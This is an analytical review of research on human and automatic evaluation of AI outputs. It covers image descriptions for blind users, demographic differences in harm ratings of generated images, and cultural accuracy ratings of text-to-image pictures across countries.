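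Other scores compare a new description with existing ones written by people. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rhea Kapur and Elisa Kreiss, which found that these scores are biased against blind and low-vision users' preferences. One likely reason is that sighted people wrote most of the existing descriptions, so a longer or more detailed new description loses points for differing from them.

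*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) trained CLIP to give higher scores to descriptions meant to replace an image than to captions meant to appear beside it. After this training, CLIP's scores matched blind people's ratings more closely than before.

### Sighted people judging on blind users' behalf

Blind annotators are hard to recruit in large numbers because blind people are a small part of the population and, as Kreiss and colleagues note, the usual crowd-work platforms are inaccessible to them. Two teams that included researchers from KAIST, a South Korean university, therefore had sighted people do most of the judging.

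Kang and colleagues had two AI models write four descriptions of each of about 1,000 school science diagrams. Thirty sighted annotators chose between descriptions, rated them and picked the best sentence in each. The researchers turned these judgments into about 16,000 preference pairs. Only about 2,000 record a direct choice between two descriptions, and another 4,000 come from the ratings. The researchers made the remaining 10,000 by deleting the best sentence from one copy of a description and a different sentence from the other.

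They used the pairs to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Eight blind or low-vision teachers from schools for the blind then rated the models' descriptions from before and after training. The table shows how much the ratings changed, in standard deviations, based on figures from Kang and colleagues.

| Quality rated by the teachers | Smaller model | Larger model |
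|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Diversity | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Usefulness as a summary | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness for multiple-choice questions | 0.29 | −0.54 |
| Usefulness for open-ended questions | 1.01 | −0.74 |
| Average | 0.49 | −0.17 |

Training on sighted people's judgments made the smaller model's descriptions better for these teachers, but made the larger model's descriptions worse for answering questions. According to the paper's introduction, the smaller model's descriptions became more useful by an average of 1.67 standard deviations, but the three usefulness figures here average 0.50. The larger model did improve by an average of 0.58 when the researchers combined training with a more elaborate prompt, mostly because its descriptions became more succinct.

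Even the smaller model's gain may have little to do with the sighted annotators' preferences. Before the preference training, the researchers trained both models on 4,000 descriptions from larger or more capable models, and a small model can improve a lot by imitating those. The teachers also made only 320 comparisons in total across several pairs of systems, so the individual figures are uncertain. The experiment had no matching model trained on blind people's choices, so it can't show how much was lost by using sighted people's choices instead.

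Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, worked first with blind people and then with sighted people. In a small pilot study, blind and low-vision participants read AI-written directions for getting around streets and rooms. They rated how afraid the directions would make them, whether they could act on them, and whether the directions were sufficient and concise. Participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps, and disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars.

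The researchers accepted that sighted people couldn't judge a blind person's fear, so they gave 25 sighted annotators things to check in the image instead. The annotators checked for safety and invented details in place of fear, and for accurate directions and distances in place of whether someone could act on the advice. This is a sensible use of sighted annotators, who are better placed to notice errors such as a direction that leads into a wall. *CANVAS* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users placed too much trust in captions that sounded certain, so blind users' approval is weak evidence that a description is true.

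The substitution is less convincing for sufficiency, which the sighted annotators still rated directly. Their sufficiency ratings correlated with their overall ratings at 0.85, the strongest correlation of any quality, so their sense of how much information is enough had a large influence on the overall scores. Yet the blind participants in the pilot study had been divided over whether they wanted more detail or shorter directions.

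Sighted people also struggled to predict what blind users would ask. An AI model wrote requests a blind person might make in each scene, such as to cross the street, and two sighted annotators judged whether each was realistic. They agreed 62% of the time. Annotators typically accepted 60% to 80% of the requests. If each accepted 70%, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.10. Blind participants later checked the quality of the requests but didn't write them.

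Kim and colleagues then trained a scoring model to predict human judgments, using scores from GPT-4o mini for the training examples about navigation. A match between the model's scores and the sighted annotators' ratings shows that the model has learned those annotators' opinions of the directions. Only blind pedestrians can say whether the directions would be useful to them.

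## Harm ratings of generated images by thirty demographic groups

Developers of text-to-image models ask people which generated pictures are harmful, and use the answers to filter outputs and train safer models. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether the answers depend on who is asked. In their dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), 637 people rated 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model had made from it. The raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

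### Collecting the ratings

The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make a model produce an unsafe picture. Five policy raters, professionals trained on written safety guidelines, had already marked each entry as safe, unsafe or unsure. Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 pairs involving bias (such as "beautiful secretary"), 300 involving sexually explicit content and 250 involving violence (such as "people being taken by a tornado").

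The researchers favoured pairs that people had disagreed about. The entrant always counted as one vote for "unsafe", so each pair had between one and six such votes. Within each topic, they took pairs with three "unsafe" votes first, then two, then four, then one.

| "Unsafe" votes out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original entries | 34% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 44% |
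| Share of DIVE | 37% | 23% | 17% | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The selection removed most of the pictures that everyone had called unsafe. It kept many that only the entrant had objected to.

The researchers recruited men and women in three age bands (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and five ethnic categories (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). Each person rated about 50 pairs. They scored how harmful they found the image, and separately how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"), or answered "unsure". Each pair received about 32 ratings on average, from people in 20 to 30 of the groups.

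According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), 707 people took part, and the researchers judged 70 of them to be low-quality raters. Answering "not harmful" more than 35 times was one of the signs that led to a manual check. Careless raters might do that, but so might people who see little harm in these pictures. The exclusions may therefore have raised the average harm scores.

The team published an earlier analysis, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). Its average scores for every group are identical to those in the DIVE paper, so the two papers should count as one study rather than a finding and its replication.

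### How far apart the groups were

Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a chance-corrected measure, partly because of the choice of pictures. Such measures compare how much raters differ over the same picture with how much ratings differ between pictures. Leaving out pictures that everyone finds shocking makes the remaining ones more alike, which lowers agreement even if every rating stays the same.

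| Average score, 0 to 4 | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The largest gap was between Black and White raters. On harm to oneself, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The usual form of this statistic counts a tie as half, so if the two tied in 40% of comparisons, the Black rater would score higher in 37% and the White rater in 23%. For bell-shaped scores, 0.57 corresponds to a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the two groups' distributions would overlap by about 90%. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than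 a man was 0.55. Between the youngest and oldest raters it was 0.503, almost no difference.

Rastogi and colleagues report that even the age difference was statistically significant. But their tests appear to treat every rating as independent, although each person supplied about 50, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed the data with a multilevel model, which accounts for some raters being stricter than others. Two of the three had also worked on DIVE. In the reanalysis, women's harm ratings were still 0.25 points higher than men's (95% interval 0.15 to 0.35), and Black raters' were 0.25 points higher than East Asian raters' (0.06 to 0.43), but age had no detectable effect.

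By the paper's figures from the same model, age, gender, ethnicity and region of birth together explain only about 2% of the variation in scores for harm to oneself. Differences between pictures account for about 22%, and differences in individual strictness for about 19%. The other 57% is particular people's reactions to particular pictures, plus noise. Two raters matched on all four traits would still differ in strictness by about 0.65 points on average, more than twice the gap between men and women.

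Some of the difference between groups may also come from how people use the scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that people can give different numbers to harm they perceive as equally severe. One person may save 4 for the worst pictures, while another uses it for anything clearly offensive. A higher average alone therefore doesn't show whether a group perceived more harm or gave higher numbers to the same perceived harm.

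All the main gaps shrank when people judged harm to others instead of harm to themselves. The probability for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the probability for women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. White raters scored harm to others 0.38 points higher than harm to themselves, while Black raters scored it 0.15 points higher. White raters' average for harm to others (1.15) was close to Black raters' average for harm to themselves (1.20), so many White raters seem to have expected other people to be more offended than they were themselves.

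A developer could therefore make a pool of raters appear to agree more by asking how harmful images would be to other people. But the raters would be guessing, as sighted annotators did when they judged descriptions on behalf of blind people. Similar average ratings also don't show that White raters correctly identified which images other people find harmful.

### The group association index

Average strictness can't reveal everything about a group. Two groups with the same average might object to completely different pictures. To look for this, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index from *GRASP* (2023), a framework for finding systematic disagreement between groups of raters:

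index = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and outsiders

An index above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To see whether a value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and check how often an equally extreme value appears. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the index from the higher of each person's two harm scores and corrected for testing many groups.

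| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Black, 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Black, 44 or over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 | No |
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 | Yes |
| White, 18–27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 | No |
| South Asian women | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.15 | No |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 | No |
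| East Asian, 44 or over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 | No |

Only three groups stayed significant, Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups within them. The youngest Black raters had the highest index, at just under 1.39, mainly because they agreed with one another unusually often, whereas Black raters as a whole stood out more because they agreed less with everyone else. Even among the youngest Black raters, agreement was only 0.33, which is low by ordinary standards, so one rater's score would be a weak guide to another's.

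The index also depends on how researchers define the groups. DIVE's "East Asian" category includes Middle Eastern people, and its "South Asian" category includes Southeast Asians. People from Seoul and Beirut may well judge a picture differently, which could explain why older East Asian raters agreed with people outside the group more than with each other.

The dataset's 30 groups combine three traits, but the published index values cover combinations of two at most. The paper's introduction claims that combinations of all three were more cohesive than single traits, but its tables don't show this. Each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per picture, which leaves very little data for measuring agreement within a group. Even the groups in the table defined by age and ethnicity supplied only about two ratings per picture.

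Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how these differences would affect safety decisions. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the picture counted as unsafe by only one of the two averages. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs where the same split appeared in at least half the runs. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that the remaining raters passed, or about 6% of the 450. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. For each harm type, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed.

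These numbers are modest for pictures selected to be contentious. An ordinary set of generated images would probably produce fewer such splits, but a service that generates millions of pictures would still produce many.

### Policy raters and everyone else

The policy raters and the demographically diverse raters disagreed most about bias. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) report that about a quarter of the images were rated safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the diverse raters. For violence, the diverse raters sometimes rated images safe that policy raters had flagged.

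Among the demographic groups, Black raters' judgments were the closest to the policy raters' on bias, and Latinx raters' judgments were the furthest from the policy raters' on sexual content.

Automated safety classifiers showed a similar weakness. In the DIVE paper, the policy raters' majority vote flagged 24% of the pairs, while the classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma flagged 34% and 25%, respectively.

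| Type of harm | Pairs | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

Policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all missed a large share of the bias pairs that the diverse raters called unsafe. Policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent pairs, while ShieldGemma did better only on the explicit pairs.

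The selection of pictures exaggerates how much policy raters miss. Most policy raters had called the picture unsafe in 53% of the original entries, but in only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. Many of the pictures the researchers left out would have been ones on which policy raters and the public agreed. The comparison between types of harm is more trustworthy, because the same selection rule applied to each type, but some types may have had more contested pictures to choose from.

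The scoring also makes the diverse raters look more sensitive. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each person's two scores, then the most common result for each picture. So a rater who wasn't offended at all but thought others would be "completely" offended counted as a 4.

Mishra and colleagues also note that crowd raters indicate their own safety preferences, whereas trained policy raters follow prescribed guidelines. One White woman commented on a picture of a secretary, "A secretary does not have to be a woman." If the guidelines don't treat such a stereotype as a violation, a policy rater who passes the picture has done the job correctly, and the policy needs fixing. The researchers didn't collect the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they can't separate the effects of training and background.

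### Steering a model towards a group's view

If a language model could predict how each group would react, developers would need fewer human ratings. Rastogi and colleagues tested this idea with a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, which accepts images. They showed it each prompt and image and asked for a harm score. In another version of the request, they told it to take the perspective of one of the 30 groups.

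The model's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.024 when no demographic group was specified and 0.23 when one was. Adding five examples of human ratings made no further difference on average.

This may not be evidence that the model has learned something about each group, because the two requests also differed in how they described the scale. The version with a group defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The version without one asked for a harmfulness score between 0 and 4 but didn't specify which end meant harm. The gain may have come from explaining the scale. This would fit the results, since the gain was about the same for all five ethnic groups. A fair baseline would explain the scale and leave out the group.

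The correlations also pair each simulated group only with its real counterpart. They can't show whether the ratings simulated for young Black women matched those of real young Black women better than those of older White men, as steering would require. But 0.23 may be less disappointing than the researchers suggest, because they compared the model mostly with single ratings from people who barely agreed with each other.

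Saakyan and colleagues tested the idea on text by asking four models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, whether raters from countries with different values would find a text unsafe. On the one dataset with raters from all four of their value groups, no model consistently did better than always answering "unsafe". Two models they trained for the purpose were slightly more useful for finding texts that only one group objected to. The better one scored 0.72 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.67 for always saying yes. All the models were small, so larger ones might do better.

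### Two countries of residence, fifty of birth

DIVE's raters all came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. They had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English and have some education beyond secondary school. They also had to agree in advance to see harmful content, which probably kept out some of the people such pictures would upset most.

The results are therefore evidence about groups within two English-speaking countries. A Black rater in London and a White rater in Ohio may see a picture differently more because of racism at home than because of a foreign culture. DIVE can't show how people in Lagos or Seoul would rate the same pictures. That would require local raters, as in the study of national customs in ten countries.

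Its raters were born in 50 countries, however, and Saakyan and colleagues used this to look for an effect of culture. They grouped the birthplaces into cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by answers to the World Values Survey. On its own, zone of birth predicted harm scores. Raters born in the zone labelled "African-Islamic" gave harm scores 0.33 points higher than those born in English-speaking countries. When the statistical model also included age, gender and ethnicity, this gap fell to 0.18, and the zones as a whole added no detectable predictive power (p = 0.58).

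In the same analysis of seven other datasets, mostly of text, zones improved the predictions for six. Culture may well matter for images too, but DIVE may be a poor dataset for detecting its effect. All its raters live in the same two countries, and their ethnicity overlaps heavily with their birthplace, so the two are hard to separate in a model.

Saakyan and colleagues also report that 13.9% of the DIVE pairs they could test were "culturally sensitive", meaning that only one cultural group would call them unsafe. They divided birthplaces into four groups, by whether a country's values are more traditional or secular, and more concerned with survival or self-expression. They counted any score above 0 as "unsafe", and included a group if it had only three ratings of a picture.

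A pair can pass this test on little evidence. If three of five raters from one group call a picture unsafe, and five of fifteen from another do, the paper's formula gives a probability of 0.59 that only the first group finds it unsafe, which is above the cutoff of 0.5. But if those eight "unsafe" votes were assigned at random among the twenty raters, the smaller group would receive three or more about 30% of the time. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the cutoff to 0.7, the share of sensitive pairs in DIVE fell to 5.6%. At 0.9 it was 0.45%, or four pictures out of 887.

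## Generated images of national customs rated in ten countries

DIVE's raters lived in only two countries, while *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from ten: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four text-to-image models generated images of greetings, points of etiquette, religious practices, family scenes and holidays from each country, and people raised in that country judged how well each image matched its prompt.

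### Explicit and implicit expectations

One prompt was "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". The bride, the groom and the vows are explicit expectations because the prompt states them. A sacred fire and a priest are implicit expectations, which people who know such weddings would have even though the prompt doesn't mention them. A picture of a couple in wedding clothes can meet every explicit expectation and still look wrong to an Indian rater because there is no fire.

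Someone who has never seen a Hindu wedding can check an image for the bride and groom but wouldn't know to look for the ceremonial fire. Given a beautifully lit image without the fire and a duller one with it, that person could easily choose the first. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor good lighting but wouldn't learn that the fire matters.

The prompts came from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work that teaches Australians about the country's migrant communities. GPT-4o turned passages from it into short scenes, such as grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple. After an automatic check, three people who knew the culture voted on whether they would see each scene there and whether it fitted their values. The researchers kept the 983 prompts that won a majority, about a third of which were about holidays and other significant dates.

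Two of the image models were open (Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large) and two were commercial (Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image). Each model made one image per prompt, but safety filters blocked 290 prompts for Imagen 3, mostly because they involved children, and 5 for GPT-Image. Three people rated each of the resulting 3,637 images, for a total of 10,911 ratings.

Raters had to be nationals born in the country who had spent most of their childhood there. All except the Chinese raters also had to still live there. The pools ranged from 25 people in Japan to 83 in South Africa. Raters scored alignment with the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. For scores below 1, they marked whether the fault was explicit, implicit or both, and explained it in writing. They also scored image quality, flagged stereotypes and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

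### What the raters faulted

Raters gave less than full marks for alignment 44% of the time.

| What the rater faulted | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit elements only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit elements only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

The paper's headline figures of 68% for explicit failures and 49% for implicit ones are percentages of the imperfect ratings only, and some ratings count toward both. Raters identified explicit failures in about 30% of all ratings and implicit failures in about 22%.

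Many of the explicit faults had little to do with culture. Two German raters struggled to see the hug in a picture meant to show friends hugging at a café, and two Canadians found no proper queue in one meant to show shoppers lining up for Boxing Day sales. People anywhere could have noticed these mistakes. The 44% therefore measures how often models drew national customs imperfectly, and they got the culture wrong less often than that.

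GPT-Image had the highest average alignment (0.85), followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion (0.66) and Flux (0.63). GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between explicit and implicit, while most errors by the two open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, were explicit. Raters flagged stereotypes in 10–16% of images, depending on the model. Flux had the fewest even though it followed prompts worst, so a model can produce fewer stereotypes without depicting a culture well.

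One picture per prompt might not represent what a model usually produces. To check, the researchers had Flux generate four pictures for each prompt and found that the four contained the equivalent of only about 1.5 distinct images. They also took 20 prompts whose pictures raters had already criticised and inspected four pictures for each. In every case, at least three of the four repeated the fault. For example, all four pictures of visitors removing their shoes at a Hindu temple showed people with their shoes on. The researchers made these checks themselves and chose prompts with known problems, so the result shows that faults recur but not how common they are.

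Image models have improved much since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 1, the OpenAI model in the ten-country study, 5.25 out of 10 overall and its successor, GPT Image 2, 9.10. Progress on unstated details may be slower. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), an AI judge found that 99.6% of GPT Image 2's images matched the prompt, but also gave it the highest score for stereotyped defaults of the four models tested, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. A stereotyped default is a different fault from a missing ritual, but both concern details that the prompt doesn't specify. The explicit share of failures has probably fallen since 2025, which would leave implicit failures as the larger share.

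### Disagreement within a country

Agreement between raters from the same country was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can be read much like kappa, was 0.32 for alignment, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score.

Some raters noticed the same fault but scored it differently. Two Chinese raters objected that a bowl of porridge was not the kind eaten at the Laba Festival, which one of them said needs at least eight ingredients. One gave the picture 0 and the other gave it 0.5. In other cases, raters noticed different things. For a picture of a ceremony in KwaZulu-Natal, one South African rater said it lacked the animal hides that Zulu men would wear, and another thought nothing in the scene resembled the province.

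Age and gender may account for a little of the disagreement. Across the ten countries, raters aged 45 or over gave an average alignment score of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18–24. The largest gap was in Chile, where the averages were 0.45 and 0.77. But Chile had only 35 raters, whose average age was 31, so its older group may consist of a few strict people. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile (0.80 and 0.68) but lower scores than men in China (0.60 and 0.70).

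The overall score correlated more strongly with alignment (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), and Nayak and colleagues concluded that raters put faithfulness ahead of beauty. However, for the overall score, raters were asked how well the image reflected the prompt, so the score is less informative about their priorities than it looks.

### Strict raters or poor pictures

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about explicit faults, where the image did not match what the prompt stated. In India, China and South Africa, the comments were split roughly evenly between explicit faults and implicit ones, where the image did not meet expectations the prompt left unstated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third of the comments were about explicit faults, and most criticised missing or wrong customs, clothing and settings. Raters in Chile leaned the same way,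 but less strongly. Nayak and colleagues inferred that image models fail to meet implicit expectations more often in Asia and the Middle East.

Japan's large share of implicit complaints isn't explained by a lack of explicit faults, which could also raise that share. On pictures rated by both men and women, the average alignment score was about 0.57 in Japan and 0.81 in Germany. Since an imperfect rating is either 0 or 0.5, at least 43% of the Japanese ratings and at most 38% of the German ones were imperfect. If two-thirds of the Japanese complaints and one-third of the German ones were about implicit elements, then at least 29% of Japanese ratings and at most 13% of German ones included such a complaint.

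Japanese raters did complain more often about missing customs, but the study can't show why, because each country's raters saw only pictures of their own country. Japanese raters may be stricter about New Year food than Germans are about cafés, models may draw Japan worse than they draw Germany, or both. The prompts also differed between countries, and some may have described customs that are harder to draw.

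Raters in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores for image quality, which was meant to cover distortions, lighting and whether the scene looked natural. Judging these depends much less on local knowledge than judging customs does, so the lower scores suggest that these raters were stricter in general. However, models may also make more visual errors in scenes that were less common in their training data. Raters also sometimes called a picture unnatural because the scene was culturally implausible, so the quality scores partly reflect cultural judgments.

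The images also seem to have differed between countries. In a CLIP comparison of Imagen 3's images, those for Asian countries formed distinct groups, while those for other regions overlapped. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country, which could affect how they classified a fault. If a family doesn't look Polish, one rater may blame the word "Polish" in the prompt and call the fault explicit, while another may blame the furniture and call it implicit. The words that raters highlighted most included "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese". Part of the contrast between countries may therefore come from raters classifying similar complaints differently.

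To tell whether low ratings come from strict raters or poor pictures, researchers need people from several countries to judge the same images. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) did this for everyday objects such as cars, bags and cooking pots in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. One person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia judged each picture. They often disagreed on whether exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of a region were representative of it. But with only one rater per region, a disagreement over any particular picture could reflect purely personal differences rather than regional ones.

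In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese raters judged the same 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture. Both groups agreed closely on which culture each picture belonged to, but their average scores on evaluative questions had a correlation of −0.12. The American raters scored American pictures 2.2 points higher than Chinese ones on a five-point scale, and the Chinese raters scored Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones.

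The negative correlation comes mainly from this preference for home. Within narrower groups of pictures, the correlations between the two pools were positive, from 0.04 to 0.39. Lee and colleagues had also chosen many of the items because they expected the two pools to disagree, and all ten raters were fluent in both cultures, so the result doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary pictures. It does show that raters' standards alone can produce large gaps when the pictures are identical, a possibility the ten-country study leaves open.

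Having every country rate every picture wouldn't fully solve the problem for customs, because a German rater can't be expected to know what is missing from a Japanese New Year table. Researchers could have all the raters rate a shared set of culturally neutral pictures, such as a cup on a table, to measure how strict each country's raters are. They could then adjust the scores that raters give to pictures of their own country.

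### How automatic scorers did

Nayak and colleagues compared the human ratings with the scores of several automatic systems. VIEScore uses a general model, here GPT-4o, to produce a score and an explanation. UnifiedReward is a reward model built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on a broad mix of human preferences and scores. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

| Scorer | Alignment with the prompt | Overall score |
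|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL before preference training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The human correlation of 0.38 on alignment is a low standard because it measures how well one inconsistent rater predicts another. UnifiedReward seems close to human performance by that standard. But if raters differ only by random noise around a shared opinion, a scorer that knew this opinion exactly would have a correlation of about √0.38, or 0.62, with a single rater, which is twice what UnifiedReward reached.

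HPSv2, trained on people's choices between images, did poorly on overall scores. Nayak and colleagues suggest this is because its training data covered too narrow a range of annotators and prompts. That is plausible, but HPSv2 also uses CLIP, an older and simpler kind of model than those behind UnifiedReward and VIEScore, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. HPSv2 did relatively better on image quality, perhaps because people choosing between two pictures often pick the better-looking one.

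*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested automatic scorers on pictures of social activities, such as dancing and dining, from 16 countries. Scores for how well an image matched its text again correlated poorly with human judgments. A measure that also penalised invented and exaggerated cultural details had a correlation 27% higher than the alternatives.

### Preference training that helped

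UnifiedReward's scores correlate better with these raters' scores than those of the model it was built from, even though its training had no cultural focus. The correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.31 for alignment, from 0.14 to 0.28 for overall scores, and from 0.01 to 0.17 for image quality. This counts against a common worry that training a reward model on the preferences of a narrow pool of people makes it worse at judging pictures for everyone else.

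Ordinary preference data therefore doesn't always worsen cultural fit, most likely because people everywhere agree on much of what makes an image good. Raters in Chile and Iran both want images to show the number of people specified in the prompt, and dislike deformed hands. A general model that hasn't been trained to score images can learn to detect these faults from almost any pool of annotators.

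The improvement could still hide a loss on implicit expectations. Suppose a scorer initially detects 40% of faulty pictures, whatever the kind of fault, and preference training raises this to 80% for pictures with an explicit fault but lowers it to 20% for those with only an implicit one. Of 100 faulty pictures, about 68 have an explicit fault and 31 have only an implicit one, so the number detected rises from about 40 to about 61. The scorer's correlation with human ratings would probably rise too, even though it had become worse at detecting implicit faults such as a missing sacred fire.

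The study does not show that this happened. Nayak and colleagues compared the two models on all the pictures together, and the training may have helped with implicit faults too. To find out, they would need to compare the models on pictures with only implicit faults, country by country. The result also concerns only one reward model and its starting point. HPSv2 did poorly, so different preference data, used with a different model, can give a different result.

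### Better instructions

VIEScore's standard instructions to GPT-4o didn't cover expectations left implicit in a prompt. Nayak and colleagues replaced the instructions with the guidelines they had written for human raters, which explain explicit and implicit expectations with an example from the relevant country. VIEScore's correlation with human alignment ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.32, a small but statistically significant gain.

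The explanations also improved slightly. Four language models scored how well VIEScore's reasons covered the raters' complaints, and the average rose from 2.19 to 2.37 out of 5. An instruction to look for cultural details doesn't help much if the model can't recognise them. For example, VIEScore praised a New Year picture for prominently featuring osechi, the traditional holiday dishes, but a Japanese rater pointed out that the food looked like sushi.

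Models newer than GPT-4o have related problems as judges. Lee and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the pictures that American and Chinese raters disagreed about. The models almost never gave scores of 1 or 2, even to pictures that the American raters disliked. Telling a model to judge as an American helped somewhat. Showing it five examples of human ratings did not help, and the raters' country made little difference.

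Developers can also give the extra detail to the image model. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini add people, objects, settings and mood to each country's 20 lowest-scoring prompts, then had Flux generate new images. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10, but no people rated the new images, and VIEScore is a weak substitute for human ratings. The rewritten prompts are also limited to customs that Gemini can describe. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) instead builds the distinction between explicit and implicit expectations into a reward model.

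### The case for workshops

The rating form asked people to fit their objections into categories that researchers had chosen. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues argue that this misses much of what people care about. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink includes only that someone closed one eye, while a thick one also includes what the wink meant. They argue that judging whether a picture means the right thing takes discussion among people who live in the culture.

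They ran workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants first wrote prompts about their own lives and commented on the resulting pictures alone. They then discussed them as a group for about four hours. Qadri and colleagues sorted what people said into five kinds of judgment:

- **Incorrectness.** A real thing looks wrong. The models couldn't draw Colombo's Lotus Tower accurately.
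- **Missingness.** Something people expect is absent. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that none of the pictures showed a beach, although the country is an island.
- **Specificity.** The details belong to a different region or group, as when a sari is tied in another region's style.
- **Coherence.** The parts don't belong together. In one picture, women wore jewellery at a press club where, a Pakistani participant said, women go to protest.
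- **Connotation.** Each detail is possible, but the overall message is unwelcome. Pakistani participants objected that every man had a beard.

A rater could easily report the missing sacred fire, a case of missingness, on a form. Connotation is harder to report. A picture of one bearded man isn't a mistake, and a rater who sees one picture at a time can't tell that the men in all the others have beards too. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that showing one image per prompt made stereotypes hard to identify.

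Workshop participants also disagreed about what makes a good picture. Some Pakistanis wanted more women in Western clothes, to counter the idea that the country is backward. Others thought traditional dress was more representative. One participant said officials would want a spotless Pakistan, while people like the participant would rather keep the stray cats and electricity poles. An average of their ratings would fall somewhere in the middle and wouldn't show why they disagreed.

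For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) planned to build a standard test from a list of cultural elements, but dropped the idea after workshop participants warned against a universal checklist. Instead, small groups from eight countries rated pictures of their own culture and then discussed them. The discussions sometimes changed what the ratings seemed to mean. Irish participants gave fairly positive emotional scores to family pictures, but in discussion they complained repeatedly about how much alcohol the pictures contained. They had laughed at the pictures, and the rating form had no way to record that kind of laughter.

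The Swiss group shows why matching raters to pictures by country may not be enough. Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave a picture of a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1. All three could have qualified as raters for Switzerland under the ten-country study's recruitment rules.

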